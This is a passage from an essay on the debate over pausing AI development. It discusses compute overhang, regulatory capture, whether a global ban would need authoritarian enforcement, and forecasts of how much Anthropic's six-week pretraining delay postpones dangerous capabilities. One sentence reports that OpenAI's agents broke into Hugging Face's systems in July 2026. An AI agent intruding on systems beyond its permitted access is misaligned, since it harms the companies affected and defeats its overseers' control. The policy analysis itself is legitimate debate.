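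Even a small overhang shortens the delay. Suppose better hardware accounts for half of AI progress and continues during a six-month pause, while everything else stops. The laboratories would make up three months' progress soon after restarting, so dangerous systems would arrive three months late instead of six. Safety researchers would gain six months with models like GPT-4 and lose three with the stronger models that come later. They benefit if a month with the weaker models is worth more than half as much as a month with the stronger ones. Belrose would probably say it isn't, and Bostrom's advice to save the pause for the end suggests the same.

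David Manheim, who favours a moratorium, replied to Belrose that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit. Rules that took effect during the pause could make developers scale up gradually afterwards. This answers the overhang objection well, but it makes a short pause the start of permanent regulation.

Barnett feared that people who could see a jump coming would hesitate to lift the pause, and that the longer they hesitated, the larger the jump would become. His historical examples include both a short pause and pauses that led to lasting bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a treaty ban on tests above ground. In 2011 the German government suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.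 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

### The incentives of regulators

In his comment to Wood, More wrote that regulation by a central agency is "practically always the harmful type". He recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who helped found public choice theory, which studies how officials and voters pursue their own interests. Officials get blamed for accidents at dangerous reactors they approved, but not for the loss of electricity that safe reactors they rejected would have produced. More's example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Barnett noted that building nuclear plants in the United States is still legal, yet capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

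More also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An overcautious agency would block safe training runs, whereas a captured one would probably approve the largest companies' runs and hinder newcomers. Someone who fears extinction should worry more about capture, because a captured agency might approve the fatal training run.

Wood suggested that regulation could be strict only where failure would be ruinous. More objected that nobody can ignore the incentives of agencies, and left the rest for a longer discussion. One possible safeguard is in Amodei's proposals for legislation, which would let the government block releases and training runs through a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving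 the government this power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers their judgement to that of companies assessing their own products.

More's objection is strong against the new regulators the signatories wanted and against a moratorium run by an agency. It doesn't apply to the voluntary pause, which required no agency.

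### Would a worldwide ban need authoritarian control?

More's broader objection in the January 2026 debate, according to Stellar Moments, was that only a global authoritarian regime could really prevent AI development, and that control on this scale would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. If so, the restriction could do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would deal with people who built AI despite an agreement. He described a treaty in which the United States and China agree that nobody builds it. If North Korea defected, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". This would be coercive, but it would not require a world government, since the two states could agree on one prohibition and keep their own political systems.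 They would also have to share Yudkowsky's fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a useful step but falls far short of such a treaty.

Sandberg took the scenario seriously. He said treaties have enormous influence on behaviour, even when they are boring hundred-page documents. He thought monitoring would be the harder problem, because a country that wants nuclear weapons needs massive enrichment facilities, while AI is becoming more efficient and needs less and less space.

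In 2023, Barnett thought that people might eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. Even if a ban on chip production made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms would make a pause even harder to enforce. If the computation required halved every nine months, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one in ten years. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips by their electricity use, but they would have to search homes and offices to find one.

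More's claim is wrong about a short ban but becomes more plausible the longer the ban lasts. A treaty could probably work for some years through inspections of data centres and chip factories. By the thirtieth year it might need the surveillance that More fears, unless the ban also slowed algorithmic progress. Barnett doubted that it would, because much of that work is small in scale. Cannon, who agrees with Yudkowsky that the risk is momentous, also doubts that high costs make secret development impossible.

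Barnett and Belrose both warned of tyranny, but they disagreed about how likely a ban was. Barnett considered a long ban quite possible and was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good. Belrose opposed both and thought a global pause very unlikely. In a passage that appears on *Nora Belrose*, a wiki page based on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she predicted that a partial pause would drive developers underground, with illegal laboratories in the pausing countries training their models remotely on hardware in non-participating countries.

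Belrose estimated a roughly 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a global pause succeeded, and a 1 to 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from a failure of alignment. On those figures, a successful pause would do at least 15 times as much harm as good if tyranny is as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want a ban, because he thinks extinction is nearly certain without one.

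Manheim objected that Belrose's estimate lumped together a new world body with military powers and an ordinary treaty with inspections, which he considered much less dangerous to freedom. He pointed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world government. Belrose answered that she had allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought a ban would very likely need global governance to work. Another participant argued that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. That is a fair reply to the worry about tyranny, but it implies that a long ban might collapse.

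Manheim also cited CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a useful and profitable technology that the world had banned. The comparison is only partly encouraging because manufacturers could switch to substitutes for CFCs, while advanced AI has no known substitute.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In 2023 nobody could check these arguments against a real pause. Since then, companies have slowed down on their own a few times. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had to pause its model training because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

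A more deliberate delay followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was putting off the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to other projects, including alignment.

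Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland gives a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed only that run and continued its research.

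Short delays can have a larger effect if they are well timed and repeated. Anthropic also committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has more than ten times the effect, because it delays each new model's use in speeding up AI research. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

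These forecasts support the critics' claim that one company can't do much by stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own statement that a pause by one laboratory would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Outsiders also have trouble checking such a pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, and a third counted the transfer of researchers to safety work among several sacrifices the company had made.

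But the delay may do more good than the estimate of two or three days suggests, because that estimate covers only how much later the danger arrives. Anthropic also gets six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned. If it uses the time well, the model could be safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same date. The estimate also weakens the critics' argument about lost benefits, since a delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities probably won't postpone cures much either.

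The forecast is a much poorer guide to a coordinated pause, because its share of 5 to 7 per cent comes from a delay at one company whose rivals kept training. At that rate, a six-month pause would delay dangerous capabilities by 9 to 13 days, but in a coordinated pause the rivals would have stopped too. However, the 2023 signatories also wanted most research to continue, so their pause would probably have delayed dangerous capabilities by much less than six months.

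Lifland wants something far more drastic than either. He thinks governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. He accepts the critics' point about competition but treats it as a reason to negotiate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just decisions by individual companies. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said a general pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed down.

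In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two days later, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) called the proposal "dubious" and analysed it as a conflict between what benefits an individual and what benefits the group. In 2023 he had predicted that a six-month pause would make practically no difference. The AI Futures Project's forecast for a six-week delay at a single company is largely consistent with his prediction, at least about timing.
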